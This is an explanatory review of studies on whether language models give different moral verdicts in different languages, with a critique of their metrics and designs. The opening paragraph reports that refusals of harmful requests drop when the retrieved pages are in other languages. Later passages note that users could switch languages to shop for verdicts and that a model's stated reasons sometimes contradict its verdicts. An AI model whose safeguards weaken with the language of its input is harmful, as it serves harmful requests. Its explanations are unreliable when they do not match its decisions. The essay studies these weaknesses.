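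Refusal can depend on the language of text that the user didn't write. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) examined models that look up web pages before they answer. The harmful request was always in English, while the retrieved page was in English or translated into Chinese, Hindi, Igbo or Swahili. In the commercial models, refusals fell from 49.1 percent with English pages to 43.2 percent with translated ones. A further 9.0 percent of the answers based on translated pages cited difficulties with the language. Such answers do no harm, but counting them as safe would hide part of the drop in refusals, and they could become harmful once the models read languages such as Igbo better.

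## Moral judgments given by the same model in different languages

A study of moral dilemmas can compare a model's verdicts with human judgments or with its own verdicts in another language, and the two comparisons can give quite different results.

### Early tests

The first multilingual studies borrowed tests from psychology. Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, used the Defining Issues Test, in which the respondent gives a verdict on a dilemma and then ranks the four most important of 12 considerations. These count for 40, 30, 20 and 10 points, and the main score is the total for those that appeal to general principles rather than to self-interest or convention. They gave nine dilemmas to GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama-2-Chat-70B. The models scored much lower in Hindi and Swahili than in English, Spanish, Russian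 and Chinese. They scored well in both Russian and English but often gave different verdicts in the two languages.

*Whose Morality Do They Speak?* gave four models a 36-item moral foundations questionnaire in eight languages and compared their answers with those of people who had answered it in the same languages. It found that some models adapted to the different contexts, while others had biases that the paper attributes to their training data. Respondents rate how well each statement describes them, so the answers reveal little about how a model would judge a particular case.

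In *Moral Reasoning Across Languages* (April 2025), Zhou, Xu and colleagues tested five models on 2,170 scenarios in English, Chinese, Russian, Vietnamese and Indonesian. On the shortest scenarios, GPT-4's accuracy was 96.5 percent in English and 86.7 percent in Vietnamese. Llama-3-8B's was 88.3 percent in English and 63.0 percent in Indonesian.

Zhou and colleagues also compared languages with the Mann-Whitney test, which checks whether values in one group tend to be higher than in another. Most comparisons were not statistically significant, which they took as a sign of inconsistency. This reading is odd, because a non-significant result means only that the test did not detect a difference. It doesn't establish consistency either, because the test compares overall levels and not individual verdicts. If a model answered only the first half of the scenarios correctly in English and only the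 second half correctly in Chinese, its accuracy would be the same in both languages, but it would get every scenario right in one language and wrong in the other.

### Thirteen models and four sources of labels

The 2026 revision of *One Model, Many Morals* is the broadest of these studies. Farid and colleagues tested 13 open-weight models with 2 to 70 billion parameters, including models from the recent Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 families, in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They translated two English benchmarks and one Chinese benchmark into the other languages. The fourth benchmark, UniMoral, needed no translation because people had written and judged its dilemmas separately in each language. It has 194 dilemmas per language, each with a choice between two actions.

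The study scores models with weighted F1. For each of the two possible answers, F1 combines how often the model is right when it gives that answer with how often it gives that answer when it should. The weighted score averages the two F1 scores, weighting each by how often that answer is correct. A perfect model scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0.5 if the two answers are equally common. The table shows scores on the native labels for all 13 models together and for three of them.

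| | English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 13 models | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.77 | 0.47 | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.90 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.34 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.35 | 0.64 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

Farid and colleagues conclude that neither translation nor English labels can explain the advantage of English, since it persists when each language has its own dilemmas and judges. But the lowest scores probably have little to do with morality. Suppose a model always gives the same answer and is right in a share $p$ of cases. Its weighted F1 is then

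$$\frac{2p^2}{1+p}$$

which is 0.33 if $p$ is 0.5 and 0.13 if $p$ is 0.29. The Hindi average is therefore about what a model would get by ignoring the dilemmas and always choosing the same action. The value 0.13 appears four times among the Hindi and Arabic scores, as it might if some models gave one answer throughout.

The answer format is a plausible cause of low scores in Hindi. The models had to return their verdicts in a fixed structure, and each task had its own prompt in each language. Qwen3.5-27B scored 0.93 in Hindi on translated questions about justice but 0.13 on those about duties, a gap that is hard to attribute to its knowledge of Hindi. In one published example, the software could not find a verdict in the Hindi answer. Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model, did slightly better in Hindi than in English.

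On the Chinese benchmark, models did no better in Chinese, the language in which people had made the judgments. The 13 models averaged 0.52 in English, 0.51 in Russian and 0.46 in Chinese. These scores are all close to what guessing would give, so the order of the languages means little.

### Agreement with people and agreement between languages

A low score against native labels doesn't show that a model judges differently in that language. Suppose a model gives identical verdicts on 100 dilemmas in two languages, but the two communities disagree about 30 of them. If the model matches the first community on 90, it can match the second on only 60 to 80.

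A model can also be equally accurate in two languages while giving different verdicts. If the labels are the same in both languages and the model judges 75 of 100 dilemmas correctly in each, the 25 it gets wrong in one language may overlap completely, partly or not at all with the 25 it gets wrong in the other. Its verdicts could therefore differ on anywhere from none to 50 of the dilemmas.

Farid and colleagues counted how often a model gave different verdicts on the same item in two languages. On the English benchmarks, English verdicts differed from Spanish ones in 18 percent of cases, from Russian ones in 20 percent and from Chinese ones in 21 percent. On the Chinese benchmark, Chinese and English were the closest pair, differing in 18 percent of cases. Verdicts were therefore not generally more alike in the languages closest to the source of the labels. On the native benchmark, English,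 Spanish and Russian differed from one another in only 9 to 13 percent of cases.

On the native benchmark, the average F1 is 0.18 lower in Russian than in English, yet the verdicts differ in at most 13 percent of cases. If both languages had the same labels, accuracy could differ by at most 13 percentage points, because it changes only when a verdict changes. F1 is not the same as accuracy, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the Russian score is lower partly because Russian annotators judged differently.

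The paper describes the native scenarios as collected independently in each language, so item 50 may be a different dilemma in Russian than in English. If it is, comparing the two verdicts has no clear meaning. The disagreement rates on the translated benchmarks are easier to interpret, but they need a baseline, because some verdicts would probably change if researchers reworded a dilemma within English. Only disagreement beyond that baseline would be due to the change of language.

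### Similar reasons, weak links to local values

Farid and colleagues also examined Qwen3.5-27B's explanations for its verdicts. They had Llama-3.3-70B rate how much each explanation drew on each of ten ethical theories. Utilitarianism received the most weight in five languages, with 38 to 56 percent of the total. In Hindi, deontology received the most, with 38 percent.

They conclude that the model's reasoning is similar across languages even where its verdicts differ. The prompts may account for part of this similarity. Several specified which theory to apply, and the Hindi prompt for one task described the model as an expert in utilitarian ethics. The Hindi exception is also uncertain, because an expert's ratings of 20 explanations in each language differed from Llama's by an average of 0.07 in English and 0.14 in Hindi, on a scale where even the leading theory scored only 0.38.

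A model that had learned each community's norms should give more weight to the values that matter in that community. To test this, the researchers checked whether the moral foundations UniMoral measured in its annotators predicted the models' choices. Only four of the 30 combinations of language and foundation showed a statistically significant relationship, and one or two would be expected by chance at the usual 5 percent level. Fairness predicted choices in English and Spanish, but in opposite directions, and authority and sanctity predicted them in Russian. Care did not predict them in any of the six languages.

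These results give little support to the idea that the models adapt to local values, but the test may have been unable to detect it. With 194 dilemmas per language, it could miss moderate effects. It is also unclear why an annotator's concern for loyalty should predict whether a model picks the first or the second action, unless the first action was usually the more loyal one. It would help to check whether the annotators' values predict their own choices. If they do not, their failure to predict the models' choices is not evidence against adaptation.

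### Separating the story from the reasoning

Translating a dilemma into Chinese usually changes both the language the model reads and the language it reasons in. In *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, Li and colleagues separated the two by presenting each story in English or Chinese and telling the model to reason in either language, which gave four conditions. The instruction described the model as a native speaker who thinks only in the chosen language.

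The stories were 847 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and 1,048 Chinese dilemmas, which the researchers rewrote in the same form. Language models translated each set into the other language. Nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, completed all four conditions. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B are far larger than the models in most of the studies of models' internal representations.

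Let $Y(s, r)$ be the percentage of narrators that a model condemns when the story is in language $s$ and the reasoning in language $r$. The effect of the reasoning language is the average change when only $r$ changes:

$$\Delta_{\text{reasoning}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big(\,|Y(\text{en},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{en},\text{en})| + |Y(\text{zh},\text{zh}) - Y(\text{zh},\text{en})|\,\Big)$$

The effect of the story language is calculated the same way, with only $s$ changing. For example, Baidu's Ernie-4.5-21B condemned 54.9 percent of the Reddit narrators when everything was in English and 33.7 percent when told to reason about the English stories in Chinese. With the stories in Chinese, it condemned 57.4 percent when told to reason in English and 30.9 percent when told to reason in Chinese. On average, changing the reasoning language therefore shifted its condemnation rate by 23.9 percentage points, while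 changing the story language shifted it by only 2.7.

Across the nine models, Li and colleagues report an average effect of 7.2 points for the reasoning language and 3.5 for the story language on the Reddit posts, and 6.9 and 3.3 points on the Chinese dilemmas. The condemnation rates they list for each model instead yield averages of 11.3 and 7.2 points on the Reddit posts, and 6.2 and 2.0 on the Chinese dilemmas. The reasoning language has the larger effect in both sets of averages, but the claim that it matters twice as much is less secure.

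Translation is unlikely to explain the pattern. When the researchers translated the Reddit posts into Chinese with Google Translate, the reasoning language again had about twice the effect of the story language, on average across eight models.

Of the behavioural tests, this design comes closest to testing what happens inside a model. If a model converts English and Chinese stories into the same concepts and reaches its verdict from those concepts before it chooses its words, neither the story language nor the reasoning language should affect the verdict. If the model maps Chinese text poorly onto those concepts, the verdict should depend on the story language, even when the reasoning language stays fixed. If the model forms its judgment during reasoning that differs by language, the verdict should depend on the reasoning language. A standard test, with everything in English or everything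 in Chinese, can't distinguish these possibilities. The patching experiments on Llama-2 similarly separated the concept in a prompt from the language of the answer, but by changing the model's activations.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of reasoning language from that of story language, because a model also reads its own reasoning. When it reasons in Chinese about an English story, it has a long Chinese text to read as well. Models also did not always follow the instruction about which language to reason in. On the Chinese dilemmas, Ernie never reasoned in English about a story written in Chinese, even when told to, but it still condemned 43.6 percent of the narrators with the English instruction and 31.5 percent with the Chinese one. The instruction must have changed its verdicts in some other way, perhaps through the description of a native speaker or the language of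 the final explanation. Among the six models that followed the instruction more than 90 percent of the time, the reasoning language shifted verdicts by 5.2 points and the story language by 3.5.

To check the effect of the description, the researchers told three models to answer in Chinese but apply the same moral standards as in English. This reduced the number of changed verdicts by 12 to 33 percent compared with the usual Chinese instruction. But with only 30 stories, the reductions in Qwen and Claude seem to amount to one verdict each.

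### A general shift and changed weights

Changes in individual verdicts can cancel out in the overall condemnation rate. If a model changes its verdict on 18 of 100 stories, nine in each direction, the rate stays the same. The per-model figures show that this happened often. On the Reddit posts, changing the story language altered 18.3 percent of individual verdicts on average, and changing the reasoning language altered 17.8 percent. On the Chinese dilemmas, the corresponding figures were 16.1 and 13.1 percent.

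Verdicts shifted towards leniency when models reasoned in Chinese instead of English, but changing the story language shifted them in no consistent direction across models. Among 13,017 pairs of answers that differed only in the reasoning language, the verdict changed in 19.3 percent, and 68 percent of those changes went from condemning the narrator in English to excusing them in Chinese, for a net shift of 6.9 percentage points.

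In the threshold model, shifting every score flips verdicts in only one direction, while changing the weights flips them in both directions. Changing the reasoning language seems to do some of each, since about a third of the verdict changes went against the trend. Changing the story language looks more like changing the weights, although random errors in reading the story would produce the same pattern.

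To find out which considerations changed, Li and colleagues had five language models rate how far each narrator was guided by each moral foundation, from −2 for acting against it to +2 for treating it as the main principle. They split authority into family authority, such as a parent's, and social authority, such as an employer's. For each model and condition, they then fitted

$$\log\frac{P}{1-P} = \beta_0 + \sum_d \beta_d\, x_d$$

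where $P$ is the probability that the model condemns the narrator, $x_d$ is the rating for foundation $d$, and $\beta_d$ is its weight. The constant $\beta_0$ measures how severe the model is when all the ratings are zero. The table shows how much each number changed, on average, when only one of the two languages changed.

| | Reddit posts: story language | Reddit posts: reasoning language | Chinese dilemmas: story language | Chinese dilemmas: reasoning language |
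|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline severity | 0.177 | 0.360 | 0.232 | 0.392 |
| Care | 0.077 | 0.118 | 0.065 | 0.066 |
| Equality | 0.118 | 0.081 | 0.075 | 0.062 |
| Proportionality | 0.069 | 0.051 | 0.074 | 0.079 |
| Loyalty | 0.104 | 0.084 | 0.170 | 0.071 |
| Family authority | 0.081 | 0.053 | 0.062 | 0.078 |
| Social authority | 0.100 | 0.053 | 0.125 | 0.083 |
| Sanctity | 0.121 | 0.067 | 0.139 | 0.064 |

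The reasoning language mainly affected baseline severity. The story language affected the weights of sanctity and social authority more than the reasoning language did in both sets, and the weight of loyalty more in the Chinese dilemmas. The sanctity result is the least reliable because the five raters agreed least about sanctity.

The order of the weights hardly changed between conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. Li and colleagues conclude that models apply the same priorities more leniently when they reason in Chinese. That would help developers, who could adjust a model's severity more easily than its values. But the weights can change substantially while their order stays nearly the same. In most models the weight of care was close to −1, while those of sanctity and family authority were much closer to zero. On the Reddit posts, Grok's weight for sanctity went from −0.07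 with everything in English to −0.32 with everything in Chinese. Even a change that large may have little effect on a ranking in which care is always at one end.

### Written reasoning and internal representations

Neither study examined a model's internal workings, and Li and colleagues stress that they controlled only the language in which the models wrote their reasoning. Written reasoning doesn't necessarily describe the rest of a model's computation. For example, Sarvam-30B's use of the English alphabet in its reasoning doesn't show that its concepts were English. Similarly, two explanations that both mention consequences may come from different internal features.

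Answers with similar reasoning sometimes reached different verdicts. In the quarter of answer pairs with the most similar reasoning, 14.5 percent had different verdicts, compared with 19.3 percent of all pairs. The rate fell to 2.9 percent when the final explanations were also among the most similar. This drop is much less informative, because the explanation justifies the verdict and so tends to differ when the verdict does.

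An example from Farid and colleagues shows that a model's reason may not support its verdict. In it, someone stops exercising with a trainer because the trainer is taking a break after overworking. Asked in Arabic whether stopping was reasonable, the model said it was not, because the trainer could no longer train effectively and it made no sense to continue with her. That reason supports the opposite verdict. In Russian, the model called the decision reasonable, but its reason was that the break might mean the trainer was inefficient.

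A better way to connect the two kinds of evidence would be to repeat Li and colleagues' experiment on an open model and record its activations at the end of the story, before it writes any reasoning. If both versions of a story had the same scores along directions for care or loyalty, later differences in the verdict would have to arise during reasoning. If the scores differed, the problem would begin with how the model reads the story. The instruction to reason in English or Chinese would have to come after the story so that it couldn't affect the recorded activations.

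### Which explanation fits best?

A model's moral verdicts could change with the language for at least three reasons. The model might use shared moral concepts but weigh them differently in different languages. It might interpret some languages less accurately. Or it might have learned the norms of a language's speakers and apply them when it uses that language.

One possible explanation is that a model uses the same moral concepts across languages but gives them different weights. The internal evidence is compatible with this. Xu, Dong and colleagues found similar directions for commonsense morality and deontology in the better-represented languages, although their use of translated items would make the directions look alike anyway. The stable order of priorities in Li and colleagues' regressions also fits, as does the general shift towards leniency if it is treated as a change in the cut-off.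 The explanation still lacks a causal test, such as steering a model along the same moral direction in two languages.

Zhou and colleagues provide indirect evidence of sharing across languages. They trained Llama-3-8B on Indonesian moral scenarios with wrong labels. On paragraph-length scenarios, its accuracy fell from 58.2 to 35.9 percent in Vietnamese, but only from 72.1 to 71.2 percent in English. If these scenarios had two possible answers, as the shorter ones did, 35.9 percent is well below chance, so the model must have carried the reversed labels over to Vietnamese. Its Indonesian and Vietnamese verdicts therefore share some component, which might be a moral concept or just the way the model turns a judgment into an answer. The result should be treated with some caution because the paper also lists almost identical paragraph-level scores after training on correct labels in English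 and in Russian, which looks like a copying error.

**Poorer comprehension** probably explains much of what happens in languages that a model knows badly. It fits the low scores in Swahili and Vietnamese, the confused answer about the trainer, and Xu, Dong and colleagues' finding that moral directions were close to useless in Finnish for a model that had not been trained on it. Larger Qwen3.5 models also improved most in Arabic and Hindi, though Gemma 4 models did not. Comprehension is a poor explanation for the shift between English and Chinese, because Li and colleagues tested several models from Chinese developers, and one of these, Ernie, had the largest shift of all. Random misreading also wouldn't make verdicts consistently more lenient. Researchers could test comprehension separately by asking factual questions about each story in the same language and comparing verdicts only on stories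 that the model had understood.

**Norms tied to a language.** The best evidence that moral judgments reflect norms tied to a language comes from the models' own explanations. In one Reddit post, a woman asks her sister and brother-in-law, who are staying with her because of medical debts, to stop showering together. When everything was in English, the model condemned her for burdening guests under extreme stress. In Chinese, it excused her, saying that homeowners can set rules and that shared bathing is awkward in Chinese family culture. In another story, the administrator of an online forum deletes every controversial thread. The English answer called this censorship, while the Chinese one cited China's emphasis on a clean internet. Li and colleagues chose these cases because the verdicts changed and the reasons differed greatly, so the cases may not be typical. The model was also told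 to be a native Chinese speaker, which may have prompted the references to China.

If the models had learned Chinese norms, their verdicts in Chinese should be closer to those of Chinese people than their verdicts in English. Chinese annotators condemned half of the narrators in the dilemmas they labeled. The nine models condemned an average of 33.0 percent when everything was in English and 29.7 percent when everything was in Chinese, so switching to Chinese moved them further from the human rate. This is weak evidence, because the human rate depends on how the researchers adapted the dilemmas, and two sets of verdicts can have similar rates but disagree about individual cases. Still, nobody has shown that Chinese readers are more lenient about these stories than English-speaking readers.

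Training data offer little further support. Farid and colleagues traced phrases in the answers of OLMo-2-32B, a model with public training data, to documents that contained the same words. Most of the documents with a web address were in the language of the answer. These matches don't show where the model learned its norms, because a Russian phrase can hardly match anything except Russian text, and only about 3 percent of the tokens in the English answers matched any document. Overlap was similarly low in the other languages.

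Poor comprehension and technical failures therefore seem to best explain the results in the weakest languages. The English-Chinese results fit better with a change in how severely the model judges, along with some change in how it weighs moral considerations. Learned local norms may contribute in particular cases, such as the shared shower, but there is little evidence that they explain the overall pattern.

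### Should a model judge alike in every language?

Li and colleagues leave open whether differences in a model's judgments across languages are errors, though researchers often treat them that way. They note that safety requires consistency in some settings, while in others a model should adapt.

A model should arguably give the same verdict in every language, because translating a story doesn't change what anyone in it did. If it was wrong to demand a paternity test before supporting a pregnant woman, it was wrong whether the user asks in English or Chinese. If verdicts differ, a bilingual user could switch languages until they got the one they wanted, and a user with only one language would never learn that the answer depended on it. Language is also a poor guide to culture. Spanish speakers in Madrid and rural Bolivia may disagree about family duties, and a Chinese speaker may be asking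 about a conflict with American neighbours. Farid and colleagues themselves warn against treating a language as a proxy for a single moral outlook.

One argument for adapting to local norms is that a model imposes English speakers' norms on everyone else if it learns its moral judgments mostly from English text and applies them everywhere. Another is that many obligations depend on what people in a community expect of each other. A host who restricts how guests use the bathroom may insult them in one place and follow ordinary manners in another. On this view, giving the same verdict in both places would ignore a morally relevant fact. People's moral judgments also vary with language. Psychologists have found that bilinguals are more willing to sacrifice one person to save five when they read the dilemma in a foreign language. But this gives little reason to think such variation is desirable,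 since the effect seems to come from weaker emotional reactions and not from respect for another culture's norms.

The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Someone who thinks that right and wrong don't depend on language can agree that local expectations matter, because they are among the facts of the case. Someone who wants models to respect local norms has little reason to want an American family's dispute judged by Chinese norms just because the user asked about it in Chinese. Both could accept a model whose verdict depends on where the people involved live and what they expect of each other. They would still disagree about practices that a community accepts and outsiders consider wrong, such as punishing a daughter for her choice of husband.

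On either view, it is hard to defend a model that condemns fewer people just because it was told to reason in Chinese. Researchers could test whether a model adapts for good reasons by setting the same dilemma in Chicago and in Chengdu and asking about each version in both English and Chinese. If the model is responding to local expectations, its verdict should change with the city when those expectations differ, but not with the language alone.
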